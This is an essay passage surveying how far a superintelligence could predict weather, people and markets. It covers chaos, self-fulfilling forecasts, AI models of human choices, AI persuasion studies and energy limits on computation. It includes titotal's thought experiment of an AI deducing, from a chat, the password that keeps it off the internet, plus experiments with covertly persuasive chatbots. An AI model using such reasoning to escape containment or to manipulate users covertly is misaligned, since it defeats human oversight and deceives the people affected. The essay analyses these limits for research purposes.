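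Forecasters usually call a forecast useful while its predicted departures from the seasonal average correlate at 0.6 or higher with the actual ones. By this standard, a network that Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained was useful for 9.1 days. That is close to Heninger and Johnson's ten days, although a forecast that falls below 0.6 may still be better than an average. Most of the gains from AI so far have come within this period. For instance, Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the model's forecasts can give an extra day of warning.

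The AI weather models do not show the butterfly effect. When researchers make tiny changes to the starting conditions, the forecasts diverge far more slowly than in a physics-based simulation. Hassanzadeh and colleagues traced this to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They tested the idea on a set of equations with 8 slow variables, representing large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones, representing small disturbances. They trained twelve networks of the same design on different amounts of detail. The networks trained on every variable at every time step reproduced the rapid growth of errors, but their forecasts of the large patterns were about seven times worse than those of the networks trained on only the slow variables at longer intervals.

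Less information led to better forecasts because the simpler networks learned the average effect of the small disturbances without tracking each one. The researchers found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, an AI system with separate networks for different time steps. The network that moves forward a day at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and the one that moves an hour at a time for only 2.0. But the hourly network also feeds its output back into itself 24 times as often, which may add errors, so the experiment with the twelve networks is the cleaner test.

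Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit more directly. They took GraphCast, another AI weather model, and adjusted its starting conditions until its forecasts matched the actual weather in 2020. For forecasts starting on 61 dates, the adjusted versions stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33. Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method uses the following month's weather to find the right starting conditions.

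The result could still mean that the atmosphere is more predictable than meteorologists believed, as Vonich and Hakim think. They suggest that small disturbances may have only a weak effect on large weather patterns, and point out that the adjustments formed physically sensible patterns, such as a stronger circulation of air in the tropics. But GraphCast does not reproduce the butterfly effect, so its ability to follow the real weather for a month does not show that the weather lacks the effect too. Some of the adjustments also seem to have compensated for GraphCast's faults. After four days, the adjustments had reduced GraphCast's errors by 62 per cent but Pangu-Weather's by only 21 per cent.

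To use this discovery, an AI would have to find the right starting conditions without seeing the future. Most of the adjustments were specific to one day's weather. When Vonich and Hakim applied the average adjustment to every forecast, it reduced the error by only 1 or 2 per cent. They also needed more precise arithmetic to go beyond 14 days, because the adjustments had become too small for the usual 32-bit numbers. A superintelligence with better instruments might recover some of this information, but nobody has shown how much any instrument could supply in time.

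### From unpredictability to weakness

If detailed forecasts fail so soon, great intelligence may seem to have little practical value. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* attributes this view to the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence (2016) and to Anderson (2010). Lawrence held that unpredictability places "a fundamental limit on our ability to make intelligent decisions".

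1. Acting intelligently means predicting what each possible action would lead to.
2. In many systems that matter, uncertainty grows exponentially as the forecaster looks further ahead.
3. Extending a forecast a little therefore takes an enormous increase in measurement and computing power.
4. So beyond some point, more intelligence hardly improves an agent's decisions.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* goes further and concludes that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning. This also assumes that people are already near the point where the returns run out. The paper supports its case with an experiment in chess, a game with no chaos or hidden information but a vast number of possible continuations. The chess engine Stockfish analysed 100 positions while examining more and more continuations. Once it was examining about half a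 million, doubling the number changed its choice of move only about 5 per cent of the time.

These returns diminish, but in chess they do so at a level well above human ability, since Stockfish already plays far better than any person. In a competition, a small advantage in prediction can also produce much better results. The paper also concedes that choosing a better move 5 per cent of the time would win 60 to 70 per cent of games, and that a machine able to predict share prices five seconds before its rivals could dominate trading.

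Sotala looks to studies of human forecasters for direct evidence of how much room there is to improve on human prediction. An early study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts were no better than newspaper readers at long-range political forecasts. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein attributed this to the subject matter. They asked what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, and whether anyone could have known. But in a later Tetlock project, the best participants, called superforecasters, predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days ahead.

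The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the probabilities. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says fifty-fifty scores 0.5. In the first year the superforecasters scored 0.25 and the other participants 0.37. On yes-or-no questions, a forecaster would get those scores by always giving the actual outcome a probability of 65 per cent and 57 per cent respectively. Some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on the work. If chaos had been the main obstacle for the other participants, better habits of thought should not have been enough to look three times as far ahead; that should have required vastly better information. The questions covered months rather than decades, so the results don't show how predictable the distant future is.

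Sotala suggests that an AI could go further by tracking more causes at once. Klein found that people imagining how a situation will unfold usually handle about three causal factors, whereas computer models can include thousands. In the abstract of the first version, from 2016, Sotala states that in practice unpredictability hardly restricts how capable AI could become. In the revised manuscript, Sotala drops that sentence from the abstract and says only that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence. The evidence about forecasters supports the cautious version better, because it shows that people can improve but not how much improvement is possible beyond the superforecasters.

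### Averages, avoidance and steering

The argument's first premise is its weakest. An agent can often act well without a detailed forecast, partly because averages and odds may remain predictable when individual events are not. The repeated squaring rule gives values that nobody can forecast for long, but they always stay between −2 and 2. A casino can predict its yearly profit without being able to predict any single spin of the roulette wheel.

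Weather forecasters use the same approach beyond two weeks, giving the odds of different conditions instead of predicting the weather on a given day. Winn (2026), in *Researchers improve weather forecasts looking two to six weeks out*, calls this period important for emergency planning. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026) describes a program that learns to correct errors in these forecasts. In tests on data from 2025, it doubled the average skill of the AI system at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. That skill had been only about 0.03, on a scale where 0 is no better than long-run averages and 1 is perfect. Some information about the weather is therefore available beyond two weeks, but forecasters have so far extracted very little of it.

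Heninger and Johnson point out that even the averages of a chaotic system can be unpredictable. The typical behaviour of some chaotic systems changes chaotically over time. Others settle into one of several patterns depending on tiny differences at the start. A superintelligence might find regularities that people have missed, but it could not recover the details that chaos had made unpredictable.

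An agent can also avoid the unpredictable parts of a problem. AI Impacts describes how professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, aim it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, and repeat. The ball seldom goes near the disks. Heninger takes this as a sign that chaos limits skill, since the players must avoid part of the board. But when they do avoid it, the limit of 12 bounces has little effect on how many points a good player can score. Similarly, a town can build a sea wall without knowing which week the storm will come.

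Steering the system is a third way around the problem. A broom balanced upright on a still palm falls within seconds because any small tilt grows exponentially. Many people can keep it upright by watching it and moving their hand, even though few could predict which way it would otherwise fall.

The pinball game shows why steering is much easier than forecasting. A measurement accurate to an atom's width picks out one of about 200 million positions across 2 cm, which is about 28 bits of information. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty by five or more, which removes at least log₂(5), or 2.3 bits, so none are left after 12 bounces. A forecaster has to collect all the bits before the launch, while a player who could watch the ball and nudge it after every bounce would need only a few new bits each time.

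Suppose this player aims the ball straight back and forth between two disks, using a camera accurate to 0.1 millimetres. If the nudges are accurate, the ball will hit each disk less than a millimetre off target, and the player can keep it on this path indefinitely. A forecaster with the same camera who could not touch the ball could predict its path for only about three bounces. Heninger's ceiling therefore depends on the rule that the player may act only once.

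Feedback works only for an agent that can observe the system, respond before errors grow too large, and push hard enough to correct them. An AI could meet these conditions in a factory or a power grid, but not for a hurricane unless it could move enormous amounts of air or heat. Small pushes can have large effects in a chaotic system, but choosing one that prevents next month's storm without causing another would require the long forecast that chaos rules out. Chaos therefore most severely limits an agent that must commit to a detailed plan far in advance and cannot revise it.

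### Forecasts that people can defy

People, unlike storms, can react to forecasts about them. Suppose Ann is choosing between tea and coffee and has decided to order whichever one a forecaster says she will not. If the forecaster announces tea, she orders coffee, and vice versa, so neither announcement can be true. This would hold even if the forecaster understood Ann perfectly and the world had no chaos or chance.

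Ann's rule limits what the forecaster can truthfully announce to her, but the forecaster can still know what she will do. Someone who knows the rule can predict that she will order coffee if she hears "tea", and can write "coffee" in a sealed envelope before telling her "tea". If nobody tells her anything, she may order what she usually does.

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that keeping a prediction secret might not stop it from changing the behaviour it predicts. He imagined a person who wants above all to avoid doing what a forecaster predicts. If this person has the same facts and laws of behaviour as the forecaster, and enough computing power, they can work out the secret prediction and do something else. Some behaviour would then be unpredictable in principle, even if everything has a cause.

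David Lewis and Jane Richardson answered in 1966 that the two sides cannot both have enough computing power. The forecaster has to work through Ann's reasoning to predict her, and that reasoning includes her attempt to calculate the forecast by working through the forecaster's own reasoning. How much computing power each needs therefore depends on how much the other has. A forecaster could have enough to predict Ann, however much she has, and an opponent could likewise have enough to escape any given forecaster. Scriven's example assumes that both have enough at once, which is impossible because the prediction would then have to be both right and wrong.

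This reply favours a superintelligence over a person, since the machine can by assumption calculate far more. Ann would do better with help from an equally powerful AI. She could also let a truly random device choose for her. Then no forecaster could be right more than half the time on average, just as nobody can reliably predict the winner of a fair lottery. This protects her privacy, but it leaves what she drinks to chance.

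In the online post *Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do*, Nesov imagines a superintelligence showing someone a formal proof that they will perform a certain action. Nesov argues that a person who is willing to ignore the proof can do something else, in which case a correct proof of that kind could never have appeared. Only someone in the habit of obeying such proofs would act because of one. Nesov concludes that the decision still belongs to the person, however well the machine can simulate them.

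Nesov accepts that a superintelligence might be better than people at working out what they will decide. The claim is about who makes the decision, so it does not show that the machine's private forecasts would be inaccurate. Commenters on the post add that a superintelligence has no reason to show anyone its proof, and that if it had to, it could look for one that remains true after the person has read it. No such proof exists for Ann, who always does the opposite, but many may exist for someone who does not mind being predictable. Another commenter objects that an AI could choose what a person hears in order to bring about a particular decision, which raises the separate question of manipulation.

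### Forecasts that allow for the response

The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a public forecast about a group can be correct even when the group reacts to it, provided the forecaster includes the reaction in the forecast.

Suppose that a town publishes a forecast each Friday of the share of residents who will visit the beach on Saturday. People dislike crowds, so a high forecast keeps some of them away. Let p be the published share and f(p) the share who actually go, with

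f(p) = 0.7 − 0.4p.

If the forecast says that nobody will go, 70 per cent go. If it says that everybody will, 30 per cent go. A forecast of 70 per cent would also be wrong, because only 42 per cent would then turn up. To be right, the forecaster needs a number that equals the response to it:

p = 0.7 − 0.4p, so 1.4p = 0.7 and p = 0.5.

When the town announces 50 per cent, exactly 50 per cent go. In this example, the town could find that forecast by trial and error. Publishing each Saturday's result as the next forecast gives 70 per cent, 42, 53, 49 and so on, with each error 0.4 times the size of the last. If a change in the forecast caused a larger change than that in attendance, this procedure would swing further and further from the answer. The correct forecast would still exist, but the town would have to calculate it.

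Grunberg and Modigliani's result holds even if f is not a straight line. It requires only that f be continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the response. The difference f(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0, because attendance cannot be below zero, and it cannot be positive at p = 1, because attendance cannot be above 100 per cent. A continuous quantity that starts at or above zero and ends at or below it must equal zero somewhere, and at that point the forecast is correct. Mathematicians call such a point a fixed point. L. E. J. Brouwer's more general theorem covers forecasts of several quantities at once.

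Ann's choice has no fixed point because it jumps. If 1 stands for tea and 0 for coffee, her response to a prediction of 1 is 0 and her response to a prediction of 0 is 1, with nothing in between. Announcing a probability instead does not necessarily create one. If she orders tea whenever the forecaster gives it less than a 50 per cent chance, and coffee otherwise, her response jumps at 50 per cent and no announced probability matches what she does.

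A large group of people like Ann can be easier to forecast than Ann herself. Suppose that each of 1,000 residents goes to the beach only if the forecast attendance is below a personal limit, and that these limits are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. Each resident switches abruptly from going to staying at home, but total attendance falls smoothly as the forecast rises, in steps of a tenth of a percentage point. A forecast of about 50 per cent will be almost exactly right. If all the residents had the same limit, they would all go or all stay at home, and any public forecast could be badly wrong.

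Some groups have several fixed points. When people fear that a bank will fail, each may withdraw money because they expect others to. Suppose that the share who withdraw is f(p) = 3p² − 2p³, where p is the share that a trusted forecaster predicts. A forecast that nobody will withdraw comes true, and so does a forecast that everybody will. Because people react to the forecast, the forecaster chooses which of these happens by choosing which forecast to publish.

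A forecaster can avoid this problem by keeping the forecast secret. People cannot react to a forecast they never learn, so f(p) is the same number for every p, and that number is the correct forecast. But a forecaster who acts on a secret forecast may reveal it. If an AI expects a share price to rise and buys heavily, its purchases will push the price up, and other traders may notice and follow. The AI then has to predict the effects of its purchases, just as the town has to predict the effects of its announcement.

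Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists but does not identify it. To find it, both the town and the trading AI need to know how people respond. The town's forecaster would have to learn the figures 0.7 and 0.4 from what residents did on earlier Saturdays, and relearn them if residents changed their habits.

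## How well an outside system can model a person

The town that publishes a beach forecast needs to know only how its residents respond on average. Forecasting whether a particular resident will go is harder because it requires knowing something about that person, and an outside observer sees little of anyone's brain or recent experiences. Computation is also a limit, according to titotal, because an exact forecast would have to allow for every brain state and every set of recent events that fit what the observer has seen, which is far more than any computer could go through. An AI would therefore have to use approximate models of people, and its forecasts would sometimes be wrong.

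### A password and a cat's name

titotal imagines an employee of an AI company who chats with a new AI for a week. The employee has also chosen the password, of at most ten characters, that keeps the AI off the internet. The AI has to work out the password from the chat and get it right on the first try.

Ten lower-case letters and digits can form 36¹⁰, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, different passwords, but the AI could do much better than guess blindly. Lists of leaked passwords show which kinds people prefer, and someone who writes like a native English speaker has probably not chosen a Polish word. To get any further, the AI would have to use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each password after each remark in the chat:

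P(password | remark) ∝ P(remark | password) × P(password).

The middle term is the probability that the employee would have written that remark if that were the password. To estimate it, the AI needs a model of the employee's mind.

titotal shows the size of this task with a deliberately crude brain, in which each of the 100 billion neurons is either on or off. Suppose the AI has a template that matches the employee's brain except in a known 1 per cent of the neurons. A billion neurons are then still in doubt, which leaves 2^1,000,000,000 possible states, a number with about 300 million digits. The employee's remarks also depend on events outside the chat. An angry reply may come from a grumpy person, from someone whose boss shouted at them that morning, or from someone who lost sleep to a car alarm.

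Now suppose the AI learns from a note that the password is the name of the employee's first cat. Twenty years ago, the employee's parents adopted the cat from someone they met only once, who had already named it. The name doesn't affect anything the employee types, so the employee's remarks don't change how likely each name is. If the most common name belongs to one cat in a hundred, the best guess is right about one time in a hundred, however intelligent the AI is.

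The two examples involve different obstacles. The chat may contain faint information about an ordinary password, and a better reasoner with a faster computer could extract more of it. The chat contains no information about the cat, so only more data would help identify the cat's name.

An AI could often get more data. It could ask the employee about childhood pets, or find a vet's bill or an old photograph with a caption. The limit titotal describes comes partly from the rule that the AI has only the chat. A system with access to someone's messages, purchases and movements would know far more, and could compare that person with millions of others. It would still lack information that nobody had recorded and couldn't have records of events that had not happened yet, such as a car alarm going off tomorrow night.

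An outside system could not reconstruct the full state of a person's brain from what the person says. English carries roughly one bit of information per letter, and people speak about 16,000 words a day. At five letters a word, that is 80,000 bits a day, so collecting a billion bits would take more than thirty years of recorded speech, even if every bit concerned the brain's present state. How much this limit matters depends on how much of that state a forecast requires.

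### The claim that no model is possible

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith go much further than titotal. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that nobody will ever model the brain well enough to predict its behaviour, and that AI at the human level is therefore impossible. In slightly shortened form, their argument is this:

1. The only way to build an AI as intelligent as people is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
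2. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
5. Therefore an AI as intelligent as people is impossible.

They accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, but hold that the mathematics needed to apply those laws to it is out of reach. In what they call a complex system, the next step depends on a long history, not just the last step or two, and averaging over time loses important information. They compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine and think even an AI as intelligent as a crow is impossible.

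The first premise looks weak in 2026. The leading AI systems do not emulate a human brain, yet they prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades and hold long conversations on almost any subject. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that these systems still handle the full range of the world's problems less well than people do. However, the third premise is the one that matters for predicting human behaviour.

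Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, finds that premise unproved. Landgrebe and Smith show that known methods fail, but they do not prove that every possible method must. Computer scientists have such a proof for the problem of detecting every program that runs forever. They assumed that some procedure could do this and derived a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith instead hedge at crucial points with phrases such as "any existing form of mathematics". They also cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who thought that the necessary breakthrough would never come. Rapaport replies that physicists before Newton and Leibniz might have been just as pessimistic, since they had no calculus.

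Rapaport also distinguishes simulation from emulation. A simulation can use any method that produces the same outputs as the original, while an emulation also copies the original's inner steps. A model can also be useful without being perfect. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but Rapaport thinks it would be enough if they had fewer serious accidents than human drivers. The same reply applies to forecasts of people, since someone can predict what a friend will order for lunch without having equations for the friend's brain.

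Landgrebe and Smith come closest to a proof when they argue that any approximate model of a complex system will deviate exponentially from reality. Forecasts of chaotic systems fail in this way, which limits how far ahead they can reach but doesn't make forecasting impossible.

Experiments can partly answer whether the brain is chaotic. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers flashed a light at the retinas of salamander larvae and of people. At fewer than 9 flashes a second, the retina responded to every flash in the same way. Above 9, the response repeated only every second flash, above 12 only every fourth, and above 15 it became chaotic. In rabbits, activity in the part of the brain that processes smell is normally chaotic, but settles into a regular rhythm when the rabbit detects a smell it has learned.

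The evidence for the whole brain is less clear. Researchers who record its electrical activity through the skull disagree about whether the normal signal is chaos or noise. During an epileptic seizure the signal is plainly chaotic, and uncertainty about it doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Measuring a pinball to within an atom's width gives a forecaster 28 bits of initial precision, which would be lost in 8 to 14 seconds at that rate. But even if nobody can forecast a person's brain signals for a minute, that person may still reliably go to work at eight the next morning. AI Impacts therefore rejects the claim that all human behaviour is unpredictable and concludes only that some of it probably is.

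Chaos is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to copy a brain. Heninger and Johnson explain that an emulation has to replace each neuron with a simpler model with only a few variables. If the neuron itself behaves chaotically, there may be no such model that is good enough, and the emulation would then have to include the neuron's proteins, or even their atoms. If predicting people required a copy of this kind, titotal's pessimism would be justified.

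### Predicting choices without copying the brain

Predicting a system does not always require copying it. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules and has far more possible states than titotal's simplified brain, but an engineer can work out its pressure from its temperature and the amount of gas. The number of inner states indicates how hard a system is to copy, but the difficulty of predicting it depends on how many of the differences between those states affect the outcome.

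Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, tested whether a language model could predict people's choices. They gathered data from 160 psychological experiments, in which 60,092 people had made more than 10 million choices, and wrote out each experiment as text. They further trained Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, on the choices of 90 per cent of the participants, then tested how well the resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of the other 10 per cent. The new training data recorded what people saw and chose, but included nothing about their brains.

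Binz and colleagues scored each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice, so lower scores are better. Centaur averaged 0.44, and the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular experiments averaged 0.56. These scores mean that Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of 64 per cent (e^−0.44), and the specialised models gave it 57 per cent. Centaur did better in all but one of the experiments compared. It also kept its lead in an experiment that replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, and in another that offered three options where the most similar training experiments had offered two.

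In these tests, Centaur was given each person's real choices up to that point and had to predict only the next one. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, argue that this is much easier than producing realistic behaviour from scratch. Suppose someone plays two slot machines, which pay out 80 and 20 per cent of the time, and the rates swap after 50 rounds. If the player notices and changes machines once, a rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right nearly every time. But the same rule would never change machines if it played the game itself.

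When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play by itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. Unlike people, it also did not explore more when it had more rounds left to use what it learned. This conflicts with the human-like exploration that Binz and colleagues had reported on the same task. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur did worse than a specialised model at both prediction and imitation. A system that watches someone continuously may therefore predict each next step well but forecast a whole day poorly.

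In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) objects to Centaur on other grounds, calling it a step towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". Binz and colleagues first presented it as a unified model of human cognition, but toned down that claim in the published version, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). Pirolli's criticism is damaging if the aim is to understand the mind. But it counts against titotal's view of what an AI can predict, because it implies that a system can anticipate people's choices without modelling how they think.

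### From life outcomes to digital twins

Life outcomes are harder to predict than choices in a laboratory. The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues described in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020). They gave 160 research teams nearly 13,000 variables on each of about 4,200 American families, covering a child's life from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family was evicted.

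The best entries explained about 20 per cent of the variation between families in grades and hardship, and about 5 per cent in the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well as the best entries, which used more sophisticated methods.

To find out why, Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks* (2024). Some of the error came from events that happened after the child turned nine, and some from circumstances that the surveys had missed or measured crudely. No algorithm could have recovered these from the data. The rest came from having too few families to learn complicated patterns from, and a better algorithm or a larger sample could reduce that part.

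Language models learn a great deal about people in general before they are given information about a particular person. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewed 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The same people completed surveys and played games for money, then repeated both two weeks later. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, to imitate each person. The table shows how often various methods matched the person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family.

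| Source of the answer | Match with the person's answer |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer among all participants | 59.3% |
| AI with demographic facts such as age and race | 60.4% |
| AI with the interview | 69.4% |
| AI with the interview and answers to other questions | 72.8% |
| Smaller AI that also learned from other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
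| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions from demographic facts were barely more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer, but the interview added nine percentage points. Most of that gain remained when Park and colleagues deleted a random 80 per cent of each transcript, with accuracy falling only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. An AI that recorded someone for a hundred hours might therefore learn much less than fifty times what it would learn from two hours. Adding the survey answers, a different kind of data, improved accuracy more than the other 80 per cent of the interview did.

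People's own consistency is a useful benchmark for these figures, but a forecaster can exceed it. Suppose someone answers yes to a question with probability q on any given day, where q is more than one half. Their answers on two different days match with probability q² + (1 − q)². A forecaster who knew q would always predict yes and be right with probability q. If q is 0.88, the person's answers match 79 per cent of the time and the forecaster is right 88 per cent of the time. Real surveys are more complicated, since many questions have more than two options and people sometimes change their minds. Still, a very good AI could probably predict someone's answers better than that person's earlier answers do.

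The games gave a different result. In one, each player decides how much of a sum of money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI's average error was 0.27 when it had only demographic facts and 0.29 when it had the interview and the survey. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. People's own choices differed by an average of 0.21 between their first and second attempts.

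The AI expected people to act more out of calculated self-interest than they did, even when it had transcripts of two-hour interviews with them. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal more about the values people profess than about how they act when money is at stake. If so, the AI lacked information and might have done better with answers to hypothetical questions about sharing money. The experiment does not rule out that the transcripts contained the information and the AI failed to use it.

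*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test, using digital twins, which are AI models that each imitate a particular person. The researchers built the twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then gave the people and their twins 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing they were to share a certain article. They measured accuracy as one minus the average error, with the error expressed as a fraction of the scale.

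By this measure the twins scored 0.748. Models with only demographic facts scored 0.746, models with no personal information 0.734, and random answers 0.629. The twins were slightly better at telling people apart, with an average correlation of 0.20 between their answers and people's, compared with 0.145 for the demographic models. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people.

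Correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same, because correlation measures whether predictions rise and fall with the actual ratings, not how close they are. If two people rate their feelings at 2 and 4, predictions of 3 and 3 are each one point off. Predictions of 3 and 5 are also each one point off, but they show who gave the higher rating.

Peng and colleagues mostly used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, but newer models they tried did no better overall. The type of question probably explains more of the difference from Park's study. Someone's views on religion and family are a good guide to their other views on such subjects, but a poorer guide to how they will react to an unfamiliar situation. Park and colleagues did find that rich data made their simulations more individual. When the AI had only demographic facts, its answers matched those of an AI that knew nothing about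 the person 75 per cent of the time, and the person's own answers 61 per cent of the time. When it had the interview and survey, it matched the uninformed AI 64 per cent of the time and the person 73 per cent of the time.

Earlier studies reported that simulations reached 85 or 88 per cent of people's own consistency. These scores are less impressive than they sound, because on Park's survey, giving everyone the most common answer would reach 75 per cent (59.3/79.5) without using any information about individuals.

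### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

If each of 10,000 people independently says yes to a proposal with probability 0.6, nobody can predict any one person's answer correctly more than 60 per cent of the time. But individual differences largely cancel out across the group, so the share who say yes will almost always fall between 59 and 61 per cent.

Errors that all the twins share do not cancel when their answers are averaged. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical spread between people. They estimate that a survey of about ten real people would be as accurate. For example, the twins' answers showed too much trust in other people and too much acceptance of algorithms in hiring, and adding more twins would not have corrected this.

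Park and colleagues also tested whether simulations could predict the results of five published experiments, which the participants had repeated. The simulations exaggerated the effects, typically about fivefold, but the predicted effects had a correlation of 0.92 with the real ones across the five experiments. The AI was much better at predicting which treatments would have larger effects than at predicting the size of those effects, though five experiments are too few to establish this firmly. Someone choosing between two messages to send to a million people may only need to know which works better.

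### Influence without detailed prediction

A persuader can also watch how a person responds and adjust, so it does not have to predict the whole conversation in advance. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. Each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

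The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions. They chose the topics themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI moved it 12.9 points more. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of each human persuader separately, and none of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's.

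The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount it wrote. Its average reply was 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours studying how it argued. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

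None of this required much knowledge of the listener. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier set of experiments led by Hackenburg, found that giving the AI information about the person added only 0.43 percentage points to its persuasive effect on average, and never more than one point. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence produced a total effect of 10.6 points. However, personalisation may have added so little because the AI, like the digital twins, was poor at using personal information. An AI that understood individuals much better might gain more from it.

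The AI could also change what people did. In another of Hackenburg's experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Persuasion is much harder when people have not agreed to discuss the subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, regular government payments to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening. Other users had an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

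| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on a three-question scale, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95 per cent confidence interval for the shift in points | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

One obstacle was that the covert chatbots had few chances to raise the policy. They did so in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of their users never encountered it, even after Velez and colleagues added features to encourage talk about economics. The mentions were also brief and weak, with a median of 54 words about the policy, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many chances to raise the policy were no more persuaded.

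Familiarity with users did not make up for the covert chatbots' shortage of opportunities to influence them, either. The chatbots had worked with their users for weeks, and the researchers had asked people who already used AI to bring a summary of their preferences from their previous assistant. Even so, users of the covert chatbots rated them as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using them. Velez and colleagues had told the chatbots to be restrained, so a company willing to risk detection could probably achieve more. But that would move it towards open persuasion, which users can recognise and refuse.

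These experiments bear on Heninger and Johnson's suggestion that unpredictable people would be harder for a superintelligence to manipulate. An AI can shift average opinion without predicting anyone in detail, so unpredictability gives little protection against that. But their main concern was precise, long-term control over a particular person, and here the evidence supports them. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

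Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to Hackenburg's AI. A campaign that needs a majority can use such a result without knowing in advance who will change their mind. An AI that needs one particular person, titotal's employee, to reveal a password can't rely on an average, but it can try more than once if the employee keeps talking to it.

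## Energy, chips and other material resources

Everything an AI does, including predicting and manipulating people, requires computing power, which depends on chips and electricity. The supply of both is finite, but this matters in practice only if physics sets a low limit on computing, or if the limit is high but capacity grows slowly towards it.

### The least energy a calculation can use

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out that erasing information always costs energy. A memory cell that may hold either 0 or 1 has two possible states, and resetting it to 0 leaves only one. By the second law of thermodynamics, this loss of disorder in the cell requires at least an equal gain elsewhere, so the computer has to give off heat. At an absolute temperature T, the minimum heat for each erased bit is

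E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, E is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule, roughly the energy it takes to lift an apple by a metre, can therefore erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits at most. A colder computer could erase more, but on Earth the refrigerator would use up the saving.

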